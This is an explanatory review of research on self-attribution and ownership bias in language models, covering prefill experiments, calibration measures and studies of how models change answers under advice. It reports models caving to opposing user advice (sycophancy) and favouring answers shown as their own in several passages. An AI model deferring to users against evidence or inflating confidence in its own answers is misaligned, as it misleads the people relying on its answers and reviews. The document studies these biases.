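# Whether language models defend answers more when the answers are attributed to themselves

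## The question and the ways to vary whose answer it is

A large language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They sometimes give a wrong answer and then defend it, which could have two causes. The model may assign a high probability to the content of the answer, in which case it should defend the answer no matter who gave it. Or it may defend the answer because the answer appears to be its own.

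Experimenters try to tell the two apart by keeping the answer fixed and changing only whose answer it appears to be. Any resulting difference in how the model treats the answer is a self-attribution effect. This matters in practice because developers let models check their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that write a change to a program and then review it. If a model judged code more leniently just because it had written it, it would catch fewer faults in its own code than in someone else's.

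The experiment is hard to run on people because they usually remember their earlier answers. A language model keeps no such memory between requests. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that an experimenter can record a model's answer and confidence, then ask the question again without the model having access to either.

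### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model receives a chat as one continuous text, although the screen shows an exchange between two parties. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running open models, the software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or system, which is for standing instructions) and some content. A template then joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word pieces that the model processes, and adds special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. Typically, the question follows a marker that opens the user's turn, the answer follows one that opens the assistant's turn, and a closing marker ends each turn. The exact markers vary by model. To obtain a reply, the software ends the sequence with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the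 model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

The markers have an effect because of post-training, the training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in *Create a Message* that it trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. A model trained this way has learned to produce different text after a user marker than after an assistant marker.

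An ordinary chat model's only connection to what it wrote earlier is the text of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the developer resends the whole history with every request and may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A model's "own" earlier answer is therefore text in an assistant turn, which an experimenter can write, delete, or move into the user's turn.

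A prefill is text that an experimenter places in the assistant turn as if the model had written it. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for text in the last message only, which the model then continues.) Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguish three places to insert a prefill: the reasoning that some models write before they answer; the opening of the answer, about 25 words that break off mid-sentence; and a complete earlier turn, after which the user asks for one final answer. The place matters because the model has to continue a turn that breaks off mid-sentence, whereas it starts a new turn after a complete one.

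Some developers now restrict such editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends in a prefilled assistant message, though developers can still edit earlier assistant turns. Developers also send back an encrypted record of the model's reasoning with the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 fails if anything before such a record has changed, unless the developer accepts losing the record. An experimenter who rewrites an early answer in a long conversation can therefore lose the model's later reasoning. Experiments that need full control over the text tend to use open models, which researchers can run with any input. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives this as the reason for testing mostly open models.

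### One wrong answer in five versions

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra. A wrong answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", can reach the model in five ways.

| Version | Who wrote the sentence | Where it stands | What the surrounding words state about its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | the model | assistant turn | nothing |
| Prefilled | the experimenter | assistant turn | nothing |
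| User's | the experimenter | user turn | nothing, so it reads as the user's claim |
| Labelled own | the experimenter | user turn | "your previous answer was" |
| Labelled other | the experimenter | user turn | "another AI's previous answer was" |

The generated and prefilled versions differ in where the text comes from. Researchers call text on-policy if the tested model produced it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or the experimenter. If the two texts and everything before them are identical, the model receives the same input and cannot tell them apart. In practice, they differ in wording and style. More importantly for this question, a model that produces "Sydney" on its own has usually given that answer a fair amount of probability, whereas a prefill can insert "Sydney" even if the model would have answered Canberra nearly every time. The generated version therefore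 doesn't separate the effect of ownership from the effect of belief in the content. Tsui inserts errors deliberately for a related reason: a model that fails to correct its own error may lack the knowledge to correct it.

The prefilled version and the user's version contain the same sentence in different roles. Khullar and colleagues call this implicit attribution, meaning that only the structure of the conversation shows who the author is. Changing the role can also change the turn position. When "Sydney" is in an unfinished assistant turn, the model continues that turn, but when "Sydney" is in the user's turn, the model starts a new one. Tsui acknowledges that role and turn position cannot vary independently in such a design. One remedy is to close the assistant turn and then ask a further question. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager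 and von der Wense (2026) place the answer in either the assistant's or the user's message, and in both cases then ask how confident the model is that the answer is correct.

Explicit attribution states in words whose answer it is. Adding "your previous answer was" to a sentence in the user's turn both takes the claim away from the user and gives it to the model, so either change could explain a difference between the user's version and the labelled-own version. Comparing the labelled-own version with the labelled-other version avoids this problem, because the position and speaker stay the same and only a word or two changes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) uses labels of this sort for the model itself, the user and another AI. The labelled-other version removes the user's endorsement without making the answer the model's own, so comparing it with the user's version helps show how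 far the model defers to users.

The prefilled and labelled-own versions both present "Sydney" as the model's answer, one by position and the other by statement. If a model treats them differently, the way authorship is conveyed matters. The prefilled and labelled-other versions differ in both position and author, so either or both could explain a gap between them. Comparing the generated version with any of the three in the user's turn is even harder to interpret, because the origin of the text also changes. An experimenter can get around this by letting the model generate its answer, then copying it word for word into the user's turn of a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues do this, and so vary the text's origin and its apparent author separately.

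All five versions leave the wrong answer visible. Kumaran and colleagues add a control that replaces the model's earlier answer with "xx" to find out how the model answers when it can't see that earlier answer.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a model sticks to the answer "Sydney" more often when it appears in the model's own turn than when it appears in the user's. One possible reason is that the model favors its own answers, but there are several more mundane explanations.

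The simplest explanation is that the model is confident in the content. Training may have left it with a high probability for Sydney, so it would give that answer in every version, even with the earlier answer hidden. This explains why a model keeps its answers in general, but not why it would respond differently to two versions of the same sentence, unless the versions use different questions. That can happen when the experimenter uses only errors that the model made by itself.

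Copying and anchoring would make any visible answer more likely to recur, whoever gave it. In copying, the model repeats the earlier answer without processing the question. In anchoring, it processes the question, but the text in the conversation influences its answer more than what it learned in training. Kumaran and colleagues describe a test for copying in which the model is shown a wrong answer to a question so easy that it always gets it right, to see whether it repeats the error. Khullar and colleagues study anchoring with multiple-choice questions. The model rates every option, picks one, and rates them all again. If ratings rise equally for whichever option the experimenter displays, the cause is anchoring or position. A larger rise for the option the model picked needs some other explanation.

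A third possibility is that the model is merely continuing a turn already begun. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", most texts either stop or say more about Sydney, and few retract the sentence. A program that predicts likely continuations would do the same, regardless of whose sentence it was. If so, the effect should shrink once that turn ends and the model starts a new one.

The model may also treat its earlier answer as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues draw here on theories of human judgement in which people use their own past choices as a stand-in for the reasons behind them. That can be sensible, for instance if the earlier answer rested on working that is no longer visible. It can also count the same knowledge twice. Let a model give Sydney a probability of 60% and Canberra 40%. An independent adviser who is right three times out of four now names Sydney. By Bayes' rule the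 probability should rise to

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 \times 0.75 + 0.40 \times 0.25} \approx 0.82$$

If the "adviser" is the model's own earlier answer, drawn from the same stored knowledge, it adds no new evidence, and the model's confidence should stay at 60%. A model that moves to 82% has wrongly treated that answer as independent evidence. But it would move just as far for another model's equally reliable answer, whereas a model attached to its own answers would give them more weight.

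Deference to the user, or sycophancy, can hide a self-attribution effect because it makes the model more willing to accept "Sydney" when the user asserts it. When the user objects to an answer, the model's tendency to accept the objection competes with its tendency to keep its earlier answer, and the result shows only which was stronger.

The remaining explanation is attachment in the strict sense, where the model favours an answer because it has already chosen it. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias. A related pattern, escalation of commitment, is putting more into a failing plan because one chose it oneself. To establish attachment, an experiment has to show that the model defends an answer presented as its own more than an equally reliable answer from elsewhere, with the content, the visibility of the answer and the state of the turn all held equal.

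### What experimenters measure

The experiments measure different outcomes, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Kumaran and colleagues measure the change-of-mind rate, which is the share of questions on which the final answer differs from the first. They count a change whether or not the model could see its first answer when it answered again. Models sometimes switch even without advice, because their output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the rate with the answer hidden and no advice given serves as a baseline. Tsui measures correction, a stricter outcome, by inserting an error and counting the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, in the example by going on to name Canberra. Khullar and colleagues ask for ratings, such as how correct or how risky a piece of work is on a scale from 0 to 10.

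Wang and Koch test persistence under challenge in two steps. They first plant a position that the model did not hold. Then, in a separate request, they restate that position and add an argument for the model's original one. They examine how far the model's preference for the planted position survives, using only the cases where the model had adopted it. Their questions are moral dilemmas without a correct answer, so persistence does not indicate error.

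A model can keep its answer while becoming less confident in it, so many experiments also record confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, defines confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. There are three common ways to measure it.

Token probabilities come straight from the computation. At the point where the answer is due, the model assigns each candidate token a score $x_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

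$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

With scores of 3 for Sydney and 1 for Canberra, and a temperature $\tau$ of 1, Sydney gets a probability of about 88%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this to 73%, though Sydney still ranks first. Researchers use this adjustment to make overconfident probabilities match actual accuracy. The percentage measures the model's tendency to write "Sydney" at that point. Anything that makes the model repeat a word already in the text also raises that word's probability, whether or not the word is correct.

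P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the word "true" when the experimenter displays an answer and asks whether it is correct. The most direct way to measure the model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage from 0 to 100. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also use a verbal scale with seven steps from "very low" to "very high", which they convert into evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

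The choice of measure often depends on access. Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, and Kumaran notes that stated confidence is then the only one of these measures available. Researchers can still estimate the probabilities roughly by repeated sampling. For one such model, Wang and Koch collected 20 independent responses to each prompt and used each answer's share as its probability, which gives a resolution of five percentage points.

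### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers: of all the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

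$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model might rate its confidence in 100 answers presented as its own. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 40 are right (80%). It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 are right (60%). Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points, all of it overconfidence.

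Suppose the same 100 answers are now presented as the user's, and the model's confidence in each falls by 10 points, to 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. The first group is now exactly calibrated and the second is 10 points too low, so the calibration error is again 5 points, this time from underconfidence. The model has a clear ownership bias, since it is more confident in an answer shown as its own than in the identical answer shown as the user's, but it has the same calibration error either way. Whether such a bias makes a model less reliable depends on how confident it was to begin with.

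Two other measures often accompany this one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model wrongly answers Sydney, 90% confidence scores 0.81 and 20% confidence scores 0.04. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that reports 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

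## Whether a model changes its mind less when it sees its own answer

A model that repeats its answer might have done so even without seeing the first one. To measure the effect of seeing it, Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and University College London, asked models the same questions twice and hid the first answer in half of the repeats. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*, with a different set of models. According to Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the journal version includes a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion, whereas the preprint had a DeepSeek model with only 7 billion. The procedure and results below come from the preprint.

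### The two-turn experiment

Each question asks for the latitude of a city and offers two options, for example "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak? a) 16.8 b) 25.3". The wrong option is 50% above or below the right one. The experimenters chose this gap so that the model would be right about three times in four. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, has to reply in a fixed form, such as "My answer is: b". The experimenters record its answer and the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b". They calibrate these probabilities on 40,000 separate questions and use them as the model's confidence.

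A second request then starts a new conversation containing the question, an assistant turn, and a further message from the user. In half of the conditions, the assistant turn shows the model's first answer. In the other half, it reads "My answer is xx", and the user explains that "xx" replaces the original answer.

The user's message also describes an adviser, another language model with the same training data, and gives its accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The advice names the option the model rejected, names the option it chose, or is also replaced with "xx". Finally, the message tells the model that it can change its original answer and asks for a final one.

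The experimenters invented the adviser, so they could give it any answer and any accuracy. They combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy into 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

### Results with the answer visible and hidden

Averaged over all conditions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 32.5% of questions when its first answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or when there was no advice. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

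The conditions without advice give the cleanest comparison because the visible answer is the only new information. With the answer hidden, the model changed its answer on about 12% of these questions, a figure implied by the averages because the rate under agreeing advice was close to zero. These are hardly changes of mind in the ordinary sense, since the model's output is partly random. If a model chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even though the model is the same. These differences disappeared when the first answer was visible, so part of the effect comes from the model repeating an answer it has already sampled instead of sampling again.

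The model's confidence in its first answer also predicted how often it would later switch. The experimenters recorded this confidence during the first request and never showed it to the model. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, it changed its mind steadily less often as its initial confidence rose. Seeing its own answer had an effect in addition to the effect of confidence.

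The 0.21 rise in confidence adds less evidence than it may seem to, because it comes from the same token probabilities as the answer. Kumaran found that the confidence a model states in words is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right.

Three other models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview received a harder version of the task, in which the wrong option was only 6.25% away from the right one.

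| Model | Fall in the average change-of-mind rate when the answer is visible | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes under opposing advice, answer visible | Rise in confidence when the answer is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

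Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers but only 0.7% of visible ones, so seeing the answer had a strong effect. It looks like an exception under opposing advice because the advice overwhelmed this effect, and the model gave up its answer nearly every time whether or not it could see it. The o1-preview figures rest on just 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI did not make that model's probabilities available.

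The small DeepSeek model produced no usable result. It did little better than chance on questions about latitude, so the experimenters instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by eight. On that task, it changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%), which suggests that it could not interpret the advice.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested short factual questions on other subjects, each with four options. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the outcome from initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. Visibility had a clear effect on these questions too. The same statistical model, without refitting, closely predicted Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on multiple-choice maths problems.

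### Visible answers in newer models

Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old models. Huang and Zhang studied eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a conversation containing a question and the model's own answer, then asked for a final answer. Some replays included an objection from the user. For the replays without one, they compared how often the model changed its answer with how often a fresh answer that ignored the first would be expected to differ from it. They estimated this expected rate by asking the question many times.

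When models judged whether actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong or acceptable, they changed answers they could see far less often than independent answers would have differed. The gap was largest on some arithmetic problems. On the longest ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, whereas independent answers would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%.

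Models also change their minds less when the answer they see was planted in the assistant turn. Huang and Zhang took moral stories on which a model usually gave one verdict and occasionally the other, and planted the rarer verdict. Answering afresh, the models would have given the usual verdict 79% of the time, on average over nine models. With the planted verdict visible, they returned to the usual one about 42% of the time, and about 31% when the planted text also included a rationale. The rate was similar, about 33%, when the models saw an answer they had really given, in their own words.

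A visible answer can even affect the answer to a different question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He placed either "Yes" or "No" in the assistant turn after the first question and measured how this word shifted the answer to the second. The size and direction of the shift depended on the pair. For some pairs, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely, which a simple habit of repeating "Yes" would not explain. Three of the models had no post-training and also showed the effect, so it does not depend on a model having learned to act as an assistant.

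All of these answers appeared in the assistant turn, and no condition attributed them to anyone else. The results show that a visible answer influences what follows it in both old and new models, but they would look the same if models gave equal weight to any answer in the conversation, whoever gave it.

### The odd-even control

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to explain the effect. The first tested for copying, which requires a question the model always gets right on its own. Gemma 3 12B had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, and in an added condition the experimenters replaced the right answer in the assistant turn with the wrong one.

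The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and 8.8% of the right ones, averaged over the different kinds of advice. It must therefore have processed the question again rather than copying blindly.

The result doesn't rule out a mild tendency to repeat visible text. The model still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers to a question it never gets wrong unaided, although it may have kept some of them because advice favoured the wrong number. Latitude questions are much harder for the model, and the tendency should have more influence when it is unsure of the answer.

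### The invented-cities control

The second experiment concerns anchoring. On latitude questions, the visible answer is part of the conversation, while the knowledge needed to check it comes from training. A model that gives more weight to the conversation than to its training would therefore favour the visible answer.

To remove this imbalance, the experimenters invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Both the earlier answer and the facts needed to check it were now in the conversation. The model was 76.0% accurate, nearly the same as on real cities. It changed 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible, a gap of 16 points, compared with 19.4 in the main experiment.

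A preference for the conversation over training therefore cannot be the main cause. Whether it contributes is unclear, because the size of the effect does not differ significantly from the original experiment according to the preprint's text, but is significantly smaller according to a figure caption. The model may also rely on its earlier answer partly because it is easier to use than the list. The answer is a single letter just before the final message, whereas using the list requires finding the right city among 400 entries.

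### The attribution control

The most important experiment for the question of ownership changed the stated author. The user's message attributed the answer above to another language model of similar size, and the adviser remained as a second outside model. Seeing the answer no longer had a detectable effect. Gemma 3 12B changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

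This is strong evidence against several simpler explanations. If copying or anchoring had caused the effect, it should have survived the new label. The published wording changes only the user's message, which suggests that the answer remained in the assistant turn. If so, the answer's position cannot explain the effect either. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is irrationally biased towards an original answer when that answer is its own.

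The evidence for irrationality is weaker, because the new message changes more than the author. It also states that the other model's accuracy is unknown. A model that treats earlier answers as evidence would then have good reason to distinguish between the two authors. Suppose that it starts with 75% confidence and counts its own earlier answer as testimony from a source that is right 75% of the time. Its confidence rises to

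$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.90$$

If the other model's accuracy on a two-option question is unknown, a cautious guess would be 50%, which leaves the first model's confidence at 75% after it sees the other model's answer. The first calculation counts the same knowledge twice. This mistake about evidence would raise the model's confidence by 15 percentage points when it sees its own answer and not at all when it sees the other model's, which resembles what the experimenters found.

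A better control would state the same accuracy for both authors, such as by telling the model that whoever gave the answer is right 75% of the time. If the model still defended only its own answers, double counting could not explain the difference. The preprint reports the attribution control only for the latitude task, so it is also unknown whether the effect would vanish on other questions.

### How a perfect reasoner would use the advice

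The same experiment shows that models can give up their answers too easily. Kumaran and colleagues compare the model with an ideal observer, an imaginary reasoner that starts from the model's initial confidence and uses Bayes' rule to work out how much the advice should change it.

Suppose that the model has chosen b with a confidence of 0.75, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time names a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.30. If a is correct, the adviser is right, with a probability of 0.70. The ideal confidence in b is then

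$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} \approx 0.56$$

The ideal observer loses some confidence but keeps its answer. If the adviser names b instead, the two probabilities trade places and confidence rises:

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.70}{0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30} = 0.875$$

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence after opposing advice by about 2.6 times as much as the ideal observer. In the example, a reaction of that size would lower confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, and the model would switch its answer to a. Its response to agreeing advice was close to ideal, at about 1.1 times the ideal observer's. The imbalance was similar in GPT-4o, at 2.4 and 1.1, and larger in Gemma 3 27B, at 3.4 and 1.3.

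The calculation assumes that the adviser makes its mistakes independently of the model. But the prompt describes an adviser trained on the same data as the model, so the two would probably share many mistakes. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and even the apparently sensible response to agreeing advice may have been somewhat too strong.

The overreaction is clearest in how confident the model had to be to keep its answer. An ideal observer should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, it should keep any answer in which it has more than 60% confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time after advice from such an adviser unless its initial confidence was at least 92%. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%. Even when the prompt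 described the adviser as no better than chance, the threshold was 77%, although such advice carries no information and should not change any answer.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Seeing its own answer therefore makes the model overconfident, and receiving opposing advice makes it underconfident. Kumaran and colleagues measure both errors as the average gap between the model's confidence and the ideal observer's. For Gemma 3 12B, the gap was almost exactly zero with the answer hidden and no advice. It was +0.21 with the answer visible and no advice, and −0.30 with the answer hidden and opposing advice.

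When the model can see its own answer and the adviser disagrees, both errors occur and push its confidence in opposite directions. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, the experimenters found that Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice twice as strongly as it should. Yet its final confidence was on average only 0.09 too high. In Gemma 3 27B the errors cancelled almost completely, leaving a gap of less than 0.01. GPT-4o reacted more strongly to opposing advice, and its confidence ended 0.25 too low. A model can therefore appear well calibrated in a disagreement because the two errors offset each other, and a developer who removed only one could make the model's confidence less accurate.

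It is not obvious why opposing advice has so much influence. Kumaran and colleagues mention one possible cause, training on human ratings of a model's answers, which may reward deference. But they point out that sycophancy should make a model overvalue agreement as well as disagreement, and they found little sign that it overvalues agreement.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer another possible explanation. They measured how much of its initial belief a model keeps when someone proposes an answer. Their formula for the final result raises the model's initial odds to a power. Bayes' rule requires a power of 1, which preserves the initial belief in full. In nine models doing arithmetic, they found powers between 0.20 and 0.65.

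Such discounting produces an imbalance even if the model is not especially sensitive to criticism. With a power of 0.4, a confidence of 0.75 counts as only 0.61 once advice arrives. Opposing advice of 70% accuracy then lowers it to 0.40, so the model switches its answer, although the ideal confidence is 0.56. Agreeing advice of the same accuracy raises it to 0.78, when the ideal is 0.875. Gemma 3 12B did not respond too weakly to agreement, so discounting alone cannot explain its behavior. The model would also have to give the advice too much weight.

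Newer models also vary widely in how often they give in. In the experiments with moral stories, Huang and Zhang had a user write that they had thought about it and were fairly confident in the opposite verdict. This raised the share of changed answers by 38 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and about 26 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra changed its first verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays across all forms of objection. However, its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation in encrypted form, so it had more than the verdict to go on. Moral verdicts have no agreed right answer, and the user gave no accuracy figure, so there is no ideal-observer benchmark for judging which of these models responded correctly.

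Confidence had a similar role in both studies. The same objection changed a model's verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where its repeated answers had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. How often a model gives in therefore depends heavily on which questions the experimenter selects, and an average over many easy questions will understate how often it gives in on hard ones.

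### From single letters to longer answers

Most of the models in the two-turn experiment had to reply with only a letter and no working. They could not recalculate before answering, and a visible letter is easy to repeat. The result for o1-preview suggests that these conditions do not fully explain the effect. It reasons at length before it answers, yet it showed the largest effect of the four models, though on few questions.

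In longer exchanges, the earlier answer usually comes with reasoning, which gives the model more to build on. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) examined multi-turn tasks and found that a model's final answer usually closely resembled its previous response. The resemblance was about as strong whether the final answer was right or wrong. Many of the failures began with an error in an earlier response that the model then carried forward. These comparisons do not vary who appears to have written the earlier response, so they cannot show whether the effect comes from the model treating the response as its own or from the influence of any long preceding text.

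## Confidence in the same answer as the assistant's or the user's text

The latitude experiments compared a visible answer with a hidden one, so the model had more information in one condition than in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) kept the answer visible and placed it in either the assistant turn or the user turn. They could then measure ownership bias, the extra confidence a model has in an answer shown as its own.

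### One answer in two places

The experimenters tested six open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Most of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on many academic and professional subjects.

In the assistant version, the user asks the model a question, an assistant turn gives an answer such as "Answer: B", and the user then asks about confidence. In the user version, a single user message contains the question, the options, "Answer: B" and the confidence question. The model gives its confidence in a new turn in both versions, so a tendency to continue an unfinished answer cannot explain a difference between them.

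The experimenters inserted B as the answer instead of letting the model choose. They did the same with the other three options, including those the model would have rejected, because a well-calibrated model should assign low confidence to wrong answers as well as high confidence to right ones. If the model rated only the options it preferred, the data would include few low ratings.

This choice also makes it hard to explain the results by the content of the answers. A model that can correctly name Australia's capital rates Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, each once as its own answer and once as the user's. The confidence it has in Canberra regardless of who gave the answer is the same in both versions, so it cancels out in the comparison. However, most of the model's "own" answers are prefills it would never have given. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an answer's place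 in the conversation, not the effect of having generated it.

The three measures are P(True), a stated percentage and the seven-step verbal scale. For the last two, the experimenters compute the probability of each permitted reply, correct for the model's general preference for certain replies, and take the most probable one. They measure that preference by leaving out the question.

### The size of the difference

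The table shows the increase in confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) on MMLU when the same answer appears in the assistant's message instead of the user's.

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.195 | 0.416 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.070 | 0.354 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.312 | 0.121 | 0.273 |
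| Gemma 3 27B | 0.158 | 0.321 | 0.198 |
| Average of the six | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

All the differences are positive and statistically significant, but they vary widely in size. On the verbal scale, the rise for Qwen3 30B is almost the distance from "low" to "somewhat high". The percentage stated by Llama 3.1 70B rises by only 1.5 points, which would hardly matter in practice.

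The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. Gemma 3 4B has the largest bias by P(True), and Qwen3 30B has the largest by the other two measures. The bias does not consistently grow or shrink with model size. The larger Llama model is less biased than the smaller one on all three measures, but the larger Qwen3 model is more biased than the smaller one on two of them.

Confidence also rose on other tasks. Depending on the measure, the average rise was between 0.101 and 0.195 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, between 0.080 and 0.109 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and between 0.075 and 0.196 on MMLU questions without listed options. Individual results again varied widely. Qwen3 30B's stated percentage rose by 35 points on MMLU but by less than one point on GSM8K.

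GPT-5.2 is the only commercial model in the study, and OpenAI has since released several newer ones. Developers' documents offer little evidence of whether the newer models behave the same way. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

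### Four options that total more than 100%

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the six open models, the total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's answers and between about 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, depending on the measure.

These totals fit the average rises in the table. A rise of 0.158 on each of four options adds 63 percentage points, the gap between 135% and 198%. A rise of 0.181 on each adds 72 points, the gap between 243% and 315%. So the lowest totals appear to come from P(True) and the highest from stated percentages.

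Comparing the two versions gives an estimate of how much of the excess is due to ownership. With P(True), the total is 98 points too high in the assistant version and 35 points too high in the user version, so moving the answer to the user's text removes about two thirds of the excess. With stated percentages, the excess falls only from 215 points to 143, so about two thirds of it remains even when nothing presents the answer as the model's own.

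Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, offer an explanation for the part that remains. They propose that when a model knows little about a topic, merely having a claim in its context makes it more confident in that claim. It might give 60% confidence that a person was born in 1980 and, in a separate request, 60% that the same person was born in 1990. To test this, they had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its total confidence across the ten answers was higher, on average, for questions it had answered wrongly, as expected if the model is more suggestible when it knows less.

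Ownership bias adds to this suggestibility and is especially visible in some wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a cluster of wrong answers that received almost no confidence from the models when attributed to the user, but up to 60% when attributed to the models themselves. The models evidently had enough knowledge to reject these answers, but that knowledge affected their confidence much less when the answer was in the assistant turn.

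### Post-training and the chat format

In the same study, the experimenters tested how much of the models' overconfidence comes from post-training and how much from the chat format. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which is the same model after post-training, and ran the tuned version both with and without the chat template. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

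| Version | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, no template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, template, answer in assistant turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, template, answer in user turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

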